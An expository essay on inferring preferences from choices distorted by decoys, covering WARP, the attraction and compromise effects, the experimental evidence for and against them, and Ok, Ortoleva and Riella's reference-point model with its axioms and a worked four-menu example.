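# Recovering preferences from choices distorted by decoys and reference points

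## Choices, rankings and the effect of a decoy

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. It has been standard in economics since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If someone buys tea when coffee is also on sale, economists infer that they prefer tea. This assumes that the same person would not switch to coffee merely because the shop had started to sell cocoa. Experiments since the early 1980s have produced such switches, often by adding a decoy, an option that almost nobody chooses but that makes one of the others look good by comparison. Economists have proposed several ways of inferring a ranking from such choices, and these methods do not always produce the same ranking.

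In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to make choices of this sort in six product categories. For beer, the students knew only the price of a six-pack and its average quality rating out of 100 in a blind taste test. One of the examples follows.

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
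| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $2.20 | 40 |

The target costs 80 cents less than the competitor but scores 20 points lower on quality. The decoy is cheaper than the competitor, but it costs more and tastes worse than the target, so a buyer who has read the table has no reason to choose it. A decoy is an option that is worse than the target in every respect but not worse than the competitor in every respect. The attraction effect is the finding that adding the decoy makes people choose the target more often. In the related compromise effect, people choose an option more often when an added option makes it the middle one, and the added option doesn't have to be inferior. For example, a $4 beer of very high quality would make the $2.60 beer the middle option.

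### From choices to a ranking

A menu is the set of options a person chooses from on one occasion. Write x for the target, y for the competitor and z for the decoy. Three beers then make four menus that leave anything to choose: the full set and the three pairs. A choice function c records what the person takes from each menu, so that c(x,y) = y means that the person, offered target and competitor, took the competitor. Suppose that a buyer's record is

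c(x,y,z) = x, c(x,y) = x, c(x,z) = x, c(y,z) = y.

An observer can build a ranking from this record. The buyer takes x from the full menu, so x ranks first. Without x, the buyer takes y from {y,z}, so y ranks second and z last. The observer did not use the menus {x,y} and {x,z} to build the ranking, so they can serve as a check. In both, the buyer takes x, the higher-ranked beer.

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) guarantees that the check succeeds. It requires that a person who has once taken x while y was available never takes y while x is available. When the person picks a single option from each menu, this is equivalent to ruling out choice reversals, in which removing an unchosen option from a menu changes the choice. Huber and colleagues repeat an older example of a diner who refuses on principle to order the most expensive dish. The diner chooses chicken when the menu offers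 chicken and steak, but chooses steak when lobster is added. Removing the lobster, which the diner did not order, changes the choice back to chicken.

A ban on reversals is enough to ensure that the person chooses the highest-ranked option from any menu, where the ranking comes from the striking-out procedure. In that procedure, the person chose this option from a larger or equal menu containing everything not yet struck out. Removing the surplus options one at a time leaves the original menu, and no removal changes the choice because the person chose none of the removed options. The argument works for any finite number of options. The resulting axiom, WARP, is demanding. With three options, only six of the 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 different choice functions satisfy it, one for each possible ranking.

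As Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) explain in *Supplement to Preferences*, deriving a transitive ranking from the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires choices from all menus of up to three options. With ten options, there are 165 menus of two or three. If an observer sees only choices from pairs, someone might choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices satisfy WARP because no two options have each been chosen over the other, but they form a cycle. An observer with fewer menus has to assume the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such cycles directly.

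### The four-menu example

In a single person, the attraction effect looks like this:

c(x,y,z) = x, c(x,y) = y, c(x,z) = x, c(y,z) = y.

The buyer pays extra for the better beer when the shelf holds only the two worth having, but chooses the cheap one when the decoy is added. Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2018) analyze these same choices in *A Theory of Reference Point Formation*. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2011) present the same pattern, with the options labelled differently, as typical of the attraction effect.

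The buyer's choices violate WARP only in how they rank x and y. The buyer takes x from the full menu of x, y and z, but switches to y when z is removed, even though z was not the item chosen. Removing y instead of z leaves the choice unchanged. The ranking of z causes no violation, because the buyer never takes z when something else is available.

Of the four choices, the ranking x, y, z fits all but the one from the pair {x,y}, and the ranking y, x, z fits all but the one from the menu of three. An observer who treats a choice that doesn't fit as a mistake, and looks for the ranking with the fewest mistakes, therefore finds a tie.

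WARP ensures that the revealed preference is complete and transitive and accounts for the choices. Schenone (2023) notes that when WARP fails, at least one of these properties is lost, but the failure does not show which. In the four-menu example, the choices from pairs yield a ranking, y above x above z, but it does not account for the choice from all three. By contrast, if a person's choices from pairs form a cycle, they yield no ranking at all.

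The buyer may have a reference-free ranking of x and y, one that stays the same whatever the menu and whatever the reference point (the option or level against which a person judges the others). In that case, some feature of one of the menus kept the buyer from acting on it. But the buyer may instead like x better when the decoy is present and y better when it is absent, with no further fact about which the buyer really prefers. The general model of Kıbrıs and colleagues allows for this second possibility. It gives each reference point its own utility function, and they acknowledge that the model then supplies no overall criterion of welfare.

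### Why the choices need a model

One mechanism that Huber and colleagues consider would support trusting the choice between the target and the competitor alone, where no decoy distracts the buyer, over the choice from all three. A buyer who compares beers two at a time may happen to compare the decoy with the competitor first, drop the competitor, and then find that the target beats the decoy. The buyer never compares the competitor with the target, so the choice from three is no evidence of how the buyer would rank them.

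However, the same paper describes the decoy as a way of drawing attention to another item. Suppose the buyer overlooked the cheap beer on the two-beer shelf and noticed it only when a similar, inferior one stood next to it. In that case, the choice from three beers is better informed than the choice from two, which is misleading. Both explanations produce the same four choices, so an observer who wants to rank x against y has to assume something about how the buyer chooses.

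The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that requires no assumptions about how a person chooses. It ranks one option above another if, when both are available, the person sometimes chooses the first and never chooses the second. In the four-menu example, the rule ranks x and y above z but does not rank x against y. Masatlioglu and colleagues construct a case in which even this cautious rule gives a definite but wrong ranking.

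Their example is a shop with two aisles, each holding at most two products. Products P and Q come in boxes too large to share an aisle, and the shop puts Q in the first aisle whenever it has any. A customer prefers P to Q but only walks down the first aisle. She never buys P while Q is in stock, and she buys Q when P and Q are the only goods, so by Bernheim and Rangel's rule, Q is better for her than P.

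Masatlioglu and colleagues recover the shopper's true order by assuming that she buys the best of the products she notices, and that removing a product she has not noticed doesn't change which products she notices. The shop also sells R and S. She buys R from the full range, but P once Q has sold out. Since removing Q changed her choice, she must have noticed Q and chosen R over it. When R sells out as well, she switches from P to S, so by the same reasoning she had noticed R and chosen P over it. P therefore ranks above R, and R above Q. This inference depends on the assumption about attention, because a shopper whose attention worked differently could make the same purchases with another ranking.

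### Identified comparisons

A single model can often fit the same choices in more than one way. Masatlioglu and colleagues illustrate this with a person who chooses A from {A,B,C}, A from {A,B}, B from {B,C} and C from {A,C}. The person may rank C above A above B, but overlook C in the full menu and when choosing between B and C. Or the person may rank A above B above C, but overlook A when choosing between A and C. C ranks first in one version and last in the other, but both put A above B, as does every other version of their model that fits these choices.

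Under a given model, a comparison between two options is identified when every version of the model that fits the data ranks them the same way. In this example, the preference for A over B is identified, but C's place in the ranking is not. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this definition very conservative, and Kıbrıs and colleagues adopt it for their own model.

The caution applies only within one model, though. A comparison identified under one set of assumptions may be left open, or even reversed, under another. The models of these two groups do not identify the same comparisons in the four-menu example. *Revealed (P)Reference Theory* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2015) starts from another relaxation of WARP and derives from it the existence of reference options that the observer never sees.

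A model can identify part of a person's ranking only if it restricts what can happen from one menu to the next. If the observer may assume anything about which options the person notices, any choices fit any ranking, because the observer can always say that the person saw only the option they chose. No comparison between options is then identified. The restrictions that make identification possible also make it possible to refute the model, since some choices will not fit it.

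### One person's choices and the shares of a group

The four-menu example describes one person facing four menus. Castillo (2017) observes in *The attraction effect and its explanations* that most studies of the attraction effect in psychology and marketing instead compare different people who face different menus. These studies give the share of people who choose each option, and these shares have their own consistency conditions. The invented figures below show what may happen when a third option is added to a pair.

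| Case | Share of x | Share of y | Share of the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 60% | 40% | – |
| Third option draws from both in proportion | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Third option draws only from x | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Third option acts as a decoy for x | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the menu. When only x and y are on the menu, the odds of x against y are 3 to 2. These odds stay the same when the third option draws from x and y in proportion to their shares, but change in the last two rows. (Writers on single choices sometimes use the same name for a different rule, the ban on choice reversals.) Regularity is the weaker rule that adding an option never raises the choice probability of an option already on the menu. It fails only in the decoy row, where x rises from 60%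 to 70%. According to Castillo, regularity is the weakest consistency requirement for choice probabilities, and it holds in all random utility models, in which people maximise a utility that varies at random.

A group's choices can violate IIA even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose that 40% of a group rank x first, 40% rank y first, and 20% rank the third option first and x second. Everyone obeys WARP, and the shares are those in the third row. A violation of regularity, however, requires some people to violate WARP. People who obey WARP and choose x from the larger menu also choose it from the smaller one, so a group of such people cannot give x a larger share in the larger menu. If the two groups in an experiment are alike, a rise in x's share from 60% to 70% therefore means that at least 10% of people switch from y to x when the decoy is added.

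We cannot tell from the shares who these people are, or even how many there are. Anything from 10% to 40% of the group could be making that switch, with others switching in the opposite direction. This reasoning also assumes that the groups are alike. More generally, differences between people can make such data harder to interpret. Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research*, propose these differences as a rival explanation for apparent reversals.

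Testing the same people twice gives a more direct view. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later, without the decoys, which gave 552 usable pairs of choices. Students chose the target 311 times with the decoy and 290 times without it, a modest difference. In 69 pairs, the student chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, and in 40 pairs the student did the opposite. All 109 are choice reversals, but the attraction effect explains none of the 40. Students may have changed their minds in the meantime or chosen carelessly, and presumably some of the 69 reversals happened for the same reasons. The decoy may therefore not be the cause when a single record looks like the four-menu example.

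Castillo compared each person's choices from two menus, one containing x, y and a decoy for x, and the other containing x, y and a decoy for y. Choosing x from one menu and y from the other violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), even though the person never faced x and y alone. Of his 207 subjects, 100 always or almost always chose the same option, including 46 who always did, but the group as a whole still showed an attraction effect.

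## Experiments with decoys: how large the effect is and when it disappears

Huber and colleagues designed their 1982 experiment to test regularity. Most statistical models of choice implied this rule, and the psychologist Duncan Luce had remarked in 1977 that no experiment had yet contradicted it. Decoys also pose a problem for the similarity hypothesis, the idea that a new product takes most of its buyers from the products it resembles. A decoy usually lies closer to the target than to the competitor, so the hypothesis implies that the target should lose the most buyers.

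The researchers tried the decoy in four positions. In the beer example, the target costs $1.80 and is rated 50, and the other beer costs $2.60 and is rated 70. A decoy at $1.80 rated 40 widens the range of quality, and one rated 30 widens it further. A decoy at $2.20 rated 50 doesn't change that range but adds a price between the two beers. A decoy at $2.20 rated 40 widens the range and adds a price. Matched groups of students saw different decoys, and the researchers compared the target's share in each group with its share when there was no decoy.

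The target's share rose by 9.2 percentage points on average, and it rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and decoy. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The decoys that only widened the range added about 13 points, whether they widened it a little or a lot. The mixed decoy added 8 points, and the extra price level added 4. Each decoy group had only 33 to 40 students, so a single share has a standard error of about 8 points, and the evidence against regularity comes more from the consistency across products than from any one product.

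The shift was only 3 points among the students who chose again without the decoys. Huber and colleagues attribute the small size of this shift to students who repeated their earlier answers.

In a later meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, Heath and Chatterjee (1995) found that decoys changed the odds between target and competitor for both lower- and higher-quality targets, which violates IIA, but that choices violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. A group can violate IIA even if each person in it chooses consistently, so the pooled results for lower-quality targets do not show that anyone chose inconsistently.

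### Numbers, pictures and tastes

By 2014, the attraction effect was a standard topic in marketing courses. Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* opens with a class in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84%. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) could not reproduce that result. They suspected that the effect depended on how experimenters describe products. Most published studies present each product as a pair of numbers, whereas someone buying a television looks at the screens in the shop.

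In the first 19 studies, people could taste, see or otherwise recognize at least one attribute without needing a number. They drank Kool-Aid at normal or half strength, ate jelly beans, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose between a good apple, a good orange and a mouldy orange. Each study compared people who had two options with people who also had a decoy, and none showed a significant attraction effect.

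These products differ from the usual ones in many ways besides the missing numbers. Frederick and colleagues therefore kept the options the same and changed only the display. In two studies, people chose between gambles, with the chance of winning shown either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people chose between televisions, with picture quality shown either as a rating or as a sample image.

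| Options | Display | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Image | 53% | 35% |

The decoy had a large and significant effect each time numbers were used. It had no effect with wheels, and with images the target was chosen less often, though the drop was not quite significant. When the researchers repeated the television study with about 4,000 web users, they again found the effect with ratings, but not the drop with images.

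The table also gives a reason for caution about treating the choice from the pair as undistorted. Without any decoy, changing the display from numbers to pictures raised the target's share by 10, 13 and 20 points, nearly as much as the decoy added when the display was numerical. A person's choice from two options may therefore depend on the presentation, just as the choice from three does.

Numbers might matter because they let people calculate rates of exchange. For example, if three cars offer 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon for $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000, moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, but moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like a bargain. People can't make this calculation from a photograph. However, having the numbers in mind was not always enough for the decoy to work. When people wrote down estimates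 of the chances on the wheels before choosing, the estimates were accurate on average, but the decoy still did not help the target. In the equivalent test with televisions, the target's share rose from 34% to 41%.

Across their 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons with purely numerical displays, in two of five where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers, and in none of the 27 studies where people experienced or perceived an attribute directly. In the same year, Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 of these attempts produced it reliably.

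### What a fair test requires

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same journal, in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*, as did the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson. Castillo draws two conditions from this exchange. First, people must see the options as the experimenter intends, which includes recognizing that the decoy is worse than the target. Yang and Lynn, for example, used T-bone steak as a decoy for porterhouse, but Simonson pointed out that not every diner knows porterhouse is supposed to be better, and some prefer T-bone. Second, the attributes the experimenter chooses must be the ones people care about. Huber and his co-authors noted that people may have preferences over attributes the experimenter left out.

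Some of the failures look like violations of these conditions. In Frederick and colleagues' study of hotel rooms, 13% of people chose the decoy, compared with about 2% in the original experiment, so quite a few people did not find it inferior. In their study of drinks, the decoy was a store-brand orange juice meant to make Tropicana look better. It cost 20 cents less than the Tropicana, so a thrifty shopper could reasonably prefer it, and again 13% of people chose it.

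In the two studies that compared gambles shown as wheels with gambles shown as percentages, almost nobody chose the decoy in either display, so people seem to have recognized it as inferior. The attraction effect still disappeared with the wheels. This evidence suggests that visible dominance isn't sufficient for the effect, though it may be necessary.

Researchers disagree less here than the titles of their papers suggest. Frederick and colleagues accept that the effect usually appears in a numerical table where the decoy is plainly worse than the target. Huber and colleagues warned in 1982 that dominance might matter less when additional options or attributes made it harder to notice, and they asked for trials in shops and catalogues. An artificial table is enough to test regularity, because one clear violation refutes a universal rule, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a decoy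 will affect choices in a supermarket.

Later research has not settled how far the effect extends. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) reported another null result in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, and Devine (2025) cites a growing suspicion that laboratory tasks overstate decoy effects. But the effect can occur with real products, as in the three double-blind experiments described in *Caffeine's complex influence on the attraction effect*, where choices had consequences. These experiments found a larger attraction effect after 200 mg of caffeine, both between groups and within individuals, but no support for an influence at 125 mg or in hypothetical choices.

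The distinction between numbers and pictures may also be the wrong one. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) instead distinguishes quantitative visual attributes, such as size, from qualitative ones, such as flavour or style of decor. That distinction would explain the results with jelly beans but not those with wheels, which display a quantity. Rath and Marupudi, in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, describe a consensus that the effect is robust with numbers and inconsistent otherwise. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) reports that some studies of perceptual judgments found the reverse effect when the experimenters arranged the items in a triangle.

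### When the decoy hurts the target

Frederick and colleagues call it a repulsion effect when a decoy lowers the target's share. When they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and normal cherry, the share of normal grape fell from 53% to 39%. A bad example of something may put people off the good examples too. The economist David Kreps had imagined a similar case, where thinking of mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing.

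Frederick and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their suggestion that repulsion may be more common than attraction once experiments move away from abstract numbers. The target's share fell in 14 of their 19 studies with natural products, but any share the decoy gains must come from the other options, and regularity permits the target to lose share this way. The target lost more than the decoy gained in only about six of the studies. One of these losses was significant, in a choice of bottled water where the decoy was a brand named Duck Fart and the target's share fell from 70% to 52%.

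Repulsion can also violate regularity, by increasing the competitor's share. In the Kool-Aid study, cherry's share rose from 47% to 55% when diluted grape, which only 6% of people chose, was added to the menu. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

### Castillo's two effects

Castillo tested the attraction effect with single-prize gambles, partly because of the dispute over fair tests. Such gambles have two obvious attributes, the prize and the chance of winning it, and the experimenter can pay out the winnings. Real stakes are rare in this literature, and Castillo cites a review in which only one of 52 marketing experiments used them. In one of his pairs, subjects chose between an 80% chance of £7 and a 55% chance of £12.50. The decoy for the safer gamble was a 75% chance of £6, and the decoy for the riskier one was a 50% chance of £11.50. Each of the 207 subjects made 28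 choices and then played out one of them, determined in advance by a sealed envelope.

He distinguishes two effects that earlier authors had both called the attraction effect. The first is found by comparing choices from a pair of options with choices from the same pair plus a decoy, and it violates regularity. The second is found by comparing choices from two three-option menus that differ only in which option the decoy favours, and it violates the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference (WASRP), a version of WARP for choice frequencies.

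Suppose x′ is a decoy for x, y′ is a decoy for y, and the menu changes from {x, y, x′} to {x, y, y′}. Under WASRP, neither x nor y can gain more than the share x′ had. If nobody chose x′, neither can gain anything. If nobody chooses y′ either, the shares of x and y must be the same in both menus. An attraction effect violates this requirement because y gains share when y′ replaces x′.

WASRP implies regularity, so it is the more demanding condition, and Castillo expected to see it fail more often. Simple arithmetic also makes this second effect look larger. Write P(x|A) for the share of x in menu A. When nobody chooses a decoy,

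P(x|A) − P(x|B) = [P(x|A) − P(x|{x,y})] + [P(y|B) − P(y|{x,y})].

The left side is the WASRP effect, and the right side is the sum of the two regularity effects, one for each decoy. If both decoys work equally well, comparing two decoy menus therefore gives twice the effect of comparing one decoy menu with the plain pair. Castillo's comparisons between groups follow this pattern closely, since subjects chose a decoy only 10 times in 5,794 choices. The figures are in percentage points.

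| Type of decoy | Gain to safer gamble from its decoy | Gain to riskier gamble from its decoy | Effect between the two decoy menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse than its target | 5.3 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Worse than its target, with double the range | 7.7 | −3.1 | 4.6 |
| Worse than both gambles, with double the range | 0.7 | −4.5 | −3.8 |

The effect is small, and it comes almost entirely from decoys for the safer gamble. When the same person chose from both decoy menus, the ordinary decoys produced an average effect of about 7 points. An earlier experiment with gambles, by Kaisa Herne in 1999, found about 24 points.

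The second and third types of decoy help separate two explanations. According to the weights explanation, a decoy that widens the range of an attribute makes people care less about differences in that attribute. A small prize on the menu, for example, would make the difference between £7 and £12.50 seem minor. Doubling the range should then strengthen the effect, even if the decoy is worse than both gambles. According to the process explanation, the decoy gives people a reason to choose the one gamble that clearly beats it, so the effect should vanish when both gambles beat it.

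Doubling the range did not reliably strengthen the effect, which is evidence against the weights explanation. The decoys that were worse than both gambles are stronger evidence against it, because they tended to shift choices in the opposite direction to the one it predicts. When such a decoy widened the range of probabilities, people shifted towards the gamble with the higher probability, as if they now cared more about probability. The process explanation doesn't predict this either, and Castillo concludes that neither explanation is complete.

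For individual subjects, though, the process explanation does much better. Castillo classified 68 subjects as following its pattern and only 3 as following the pattern of the weights explanation. Another 10 followed the process pattern but also gave an attribute more weight when its range was wider. His criteria were loose, since he counted a decoy as affecting a person if it did so in half of the relevant cases. Subjects also chose the safer gambles more often as the session went on, which may have hidden some of the effect of decoys for the riskier ones.

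### A decoy against a default

In the experiments so far, no one owned any of the options beforehand. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021) tested a decoy against status quo bias, the tendency to keep what one already has. Each subject chose once between lotteries and then played the chosen one for money. Lottery A was safer and was the decoy's target, while lottery B had the same expected value but a larger top prize.

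With only A and B available, 66% of 74 subjects chose A. With the decoy added, 54% of 78 subjects chose A, so the target's share fell, although not significantly. A third group received a printed ticket for B at the start and could exchange it for A or the decoy. Only 37% of these 59 subjects chose A, and 61% kept B.

Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou regard this as strong evidence of status quo bias. The significant result (p = 0.003) compares the third group, which had both the decoy and the ticket, with the first, which had neither. The second and third groups differ only in the ticket, and the change in A's share between them narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059). The absence of an attraction effect is clear enough in these data, but it comes from one set of lotteries with three prizes each.

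The subjects' own explanations changed along with their choices. Of those who gave a usable explanation, 31% in the group without a decoy or a ticket said they were seeking risk or wanted the largest possible prize, compared with 68% in the group that started with B. Only one person in the group that started with B mentioned the convenience of keeping the ticket. Most people who kept B seem to have considered the alternatives and judged them by the attribute on which B was strongest.

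### From groups to one person's ranking

Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou asked each person for only one choice so that no earlier answer could influence it. This is good practice for comparing groups, but it doesn't show what the same person would choose from another menu. Frederick and colleagues' comparisons have the same limitation.

Experiments that test the same person more than once come closer to the four-menu example but still don't match it. The students whom Huber and colleagues retested chose from only two of the four menus, {x,y,z} and {x,y}. They never chose between the competitor and the decoy, and the result of that choice isn't certain, because the decoy is better than the competitor on one attribute. Castillo's subjects saw each pair of gambles in only two menus, either with each of the two decoys in turn, or once alone and once with a neutral third gamble. Nobody chose from the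 same pair both alone and with a decoy for one side. Castillo avoided this on purpose, because subjects can tell what the experiment is about when a single, plainly inferior gamble is added.

To get a complete record, a researcher would have to offer the same person all four menus, and do so repeatedly to distinguish the decoy's influence from carelessness. But when menus are repeated, people remember their earlier answers and give them again, a problem Huber and colleagues encountered.

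Experimenters know which option is an inferior version of another, but even a complete and reliable record of choices would not show this. Someone might prefer grape Kool-Aid to cherry, switch to cherry when diluted grape is also available, and choose either normal drink over the diluted one. This is repulsion, because the diluted drink has made normal grape less appealing. But if cherry is x, normal grape is y and diluted grape is z, the person's choices are exactly those of the four-menu example. An observer who sees only the choices will conclude that diluted grape is a decoy for cherry.

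## Ok, Ortoleva and Riella: the decoy as a hidden reference point

The economists Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella built a model for an observer who sees only a person's choices and does not know which options are inferior versions of others. The model starts from a simple account of the attraction effect, in which the decoy becomes a reference point and the buyer rejects anything that doesn't beat it. Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, identifies two obstacles to generalizing this account. The account doesn't show how to find the reference point in an arbitrary menu, and the attributes people compare are often neither visible nor objective. Ok and colleagues overcome both by inferring the reference point and the attributes from the choices.

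### A utility function, a reference and a region

Suppose the buyer in the beer example has two criteria, a low price and a high rating, and the decoy is the reference point. The buyer then considers only beers that do at least as well as the decoy on both criteria. The target passes, but the competitor fails because it costs more than the decoy. The buyer therefore chooses the target, even if they like the competitor best overall.

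The model has three ingredients. The first is a utility function u, which gives the person's reference-free ranking. The second is a set of criteria, each of which is a function U that scores the options in one respect. For any option z, the criteria define a region

B(z) = {a : U(a) ≥ U(z) for every criterion U},

which contains the options that match or beat z on every criterion. It always contains z, since z matches itself. The third ingredient is a reference map r, which assigns to each menu S either one of the options the person does not choose from S, or no reference at all. The choice then follows one of two rules:

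- If S has no reference, c(S) is the option in S with the highest u.
- If r(S) = z, c(S) is the option in S ∩ B(z) with the highest u.

A further condition links choices across menus. Suppose z is the reference in S, and a smaller menu T still contains both z and the option chosen from S. The person must then choose from T as if z were still the reference, taking the option in T ∩ B(z) with the highest u. Without this condition, an observer could explain the choice from each large menu with a new reference, whatever the person chose from the slightly smaller menus it contains.

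The condition does not apply when the chosen option is missing from T. If the shop runs out of the target, the decoy can no longer be the reference. It would exclude the competitor and leave only the decoy itself, but the buyer never chooses the reference. The menu of competitor and decoy therefore has no reference, and the buyer takes the competitor.

Ok and colleagues also allow ties, so c(S) can contain several options that the person is equally willing to choose. The four-menu example has no ties, and most of what follows assumes a single choice from each menu.

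### Why pairs reveal the ranking

The definition of r assumes that the person never chooses the reference. This assumption suits a decoy, since hardly anyone chooses one. It also lets the observer infer u directly from choices between pairs, by an argument that Dean sets out.

Suppose the person chooses b from a pair of options a and b with u(a) > u(b). The pair must have a reference, because without one the person would choose a. The reference cannot be b, because the person chose b, so it must be a. But a lies in its own region B(a) and has the higher utility, so the person would choose a, which is a contradiction. The person must therefore choose the option with the higher u from every pair. One of the two options may still be a reference, but it cannot change the choice.

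The same reasoning applies to larger menus. The reference always lies in its own region, so the person can pass it over only for something with a higher u. A reference may lead someone to a worse option than they would have chosen without it, but never to a better one. The option it leads them to is still better than the reference itself.

The ranking of target against competitor depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the buyer could choose the reference beer itself, and the buyer's only criterion is the quality rating. On the two-beer shelf, let the competitor be the reference. The target's rating of 50 falls short of the competitor's 70, so the buyer takes the competitor, even though u ranks the target higher. When the decoy is added and becomes the reference, both beers exceed its rating of 40, and the buyer takes the target. If the decoy is also the reference in the other two pairs,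 the buyer chooses the other beer each time. These are the choices of the four-menu example, but now x ranks above y. Kıbrıs and colleagues allow people to choose the reference option itself, and in their model choices from pairs do not always reveal the ranking.

### Options that help and options that hurt

To state the axioms, an observer needs a way of recognizing a reference from choices. With single choices, z is a revealed reference for x if there is some y such that

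c(x,y) = y and c(x,y,z) = x.

In other words, z has helped x against y. When ties are possible, z also helps x if it turns a tie between x and y into a choice of x alone, or a choice of y alone into a tie.

An option z is a potential reference for x if, for every y such that c(x,y) = x, adding z doesn't make the person switch to y. They may switch to z, since z may be better than both. Most options are potential references for most others, because adding an option to a menu usually doesn't make people switch between the options already there.

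### The four axioms

*No Cycles* requires choices from pairs to be transitive. If c(a,b) = a and c(b,d) = b, then c(a,d) = a. Someone who takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea violates the axiom. The axiom is necessary because choices from pairs follow u in the model, and choices that follow a utility function cannot form a cycle.

*Rationality of Indifference* requires that options that tie in a set S also tie as a pair, so if a and b are both in c(S), then c(a,b) = {a,b}. A diner would violate it by being equally happy with fish or steak when soup is also available, but insisting on steak when the soup is gone. In the model, two options can tie only if they have the same u, so they must also tie as a pair. If only one option is ever chosen, the axiom has no effect.

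*Reference Acyclicity* restricts how one option may affect others. If x₁ is a revealed reference for x₂, x₂ is a revealed reference for x₃, and so on up to xₙ, then x₁ must be a potential reference for xₙ. In the shortest case, an option that helps x against one rival may not hurt x against another. The following choices break this rule:

c(x,y) = y, c(x,y,z) = x, c(x,w) = x, c(x,w,z) = w.

The first two choices imply that x is inside B(z), since z helps x win against y. The last two imply that x is outside B(z), since adding z makes the person switch from x to w even though x has the higher utility, so the choices contradict each other. The restriction extends to longer chains because "at least as good on every criterion" is transitive. Suppose a restaurant's basic wine helps its better wine against some rival, and the better wine helps the best one. The best wine then matches or beats the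 basic wine on every criterion, so the basic wine cannot turn anyone away from the best.

Suppose that the person chooses x from S, and that S is the union of smaller menus T₁, …, Tₖ, each containing x. If at least one of these menus has exactly two members, *Reference Consistency* requires the person to choose x from at least one of T₁, …, Tₖ.

For a menu of three, the axiom requires the chosen option to beat at least one of the others when only those two are offered. Suppose a buyer rejects a $2.60 beer when the only alternative is a $1.80 beer, and again when it is a $4 beer, but chooses the $2.60 beer when all three are on the shelf. This is a strong form of the compromise effect, and it might be a sensible way to deal with a hard decision, but it breaks the axiom because the $2.60 beer lost to both alternatives.

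The model implies the axiom whether or not S has a reference. If S has a reference, at least one of the smaller menus contains it along with x, and the condition linking menus ensures that the person chooses x there. If S has no reference, x has the highest u in S, so the person chooses it from its pair. The second case requires a pair because a smaller menu of three or more options may have a reference even if S has none. For example, a decoy for the competitor can cancel the effect of a decoy for the target, and the effect returns when the shop removes the competitor's decoy. Kıbrıs and colleagues confirm that the model accommodates this behaviour.

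Suppose a person takes x from a large menu but y when offered only x and y. Reference Consistency implies that the person will still take x if y is removed from the large menu. The reference ranks below x, and x ranks below y, so y cannot have been the reference. Removing y therefore leaves the reference in the menu.

With three options, there are 24 choice functions, and the axioms exclude the six that contain a cycle among the pairs. Each of the other 18 combines one of six rankings with one of three choices from the full menu. Reference Consistency rules out choosing the lowest-ranked option, which leaves 12. Six of these satisfy WARP, and the other six are the four-menu example with the labels rearranged. The model thus permits twice as many choice functions as WARP, but only one kind of departure from it. Reference Acyclicity adds no further restriction until there are four options.

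*Referential Revealed Preference Theory* (Nosratabadi, 2017) relaxes WARP in another way to allow for reference points. It splits WARP into three independent axioms and gives up only the parts that a person's choices contradict. The aim is to keep as much of the classical theory's predictive power as possible while explaining both status quo bias and the attraction effect.

### The verdict on the four-menu example

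The buyer's record is

c(x,y,z) = x, c(x,y) = y, c(x,z) = x, c(y,z) = y.

Choices from pairs follow u, so y ranks above x, and x above z. Without a reference, the buyer would choose y from the full menu. The buyer chose x, so the menu must have a reference. The reference cannot be x, because the buyer chose x. It cannot be y either, because y lies in its own region and has the highest utility of the three, so the buyer would choose y. The reference is therefore z, and its region must include x, which the buyer chose, and exclude y, which the buyer would otherwise have chosen.

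Every version of the model that fits the four choices has the same complete ranking and the same reference in the full menu, and in every version that reference keeps the buyer from choosing y. Under this model, a buyer who takes the target when the decoy is present makes a mistake by their own ranking.

Two of the buyer's four choices determine the other two. If the buyer takes x from the full menu and y from {x,y}, Reference Consistency requires c(x,z) = x, and No Cycles then requires c(y,z) = y. So for each of the 69 reversals in favour of the target among the students whom Huber and colleagues retested, the model predicts what the student would choose from the two menus the student never saw. The student must choose the target over the decoy, and the competitor over the decoy. A student who switched but preferred the decoy to the competitor would refute the model.

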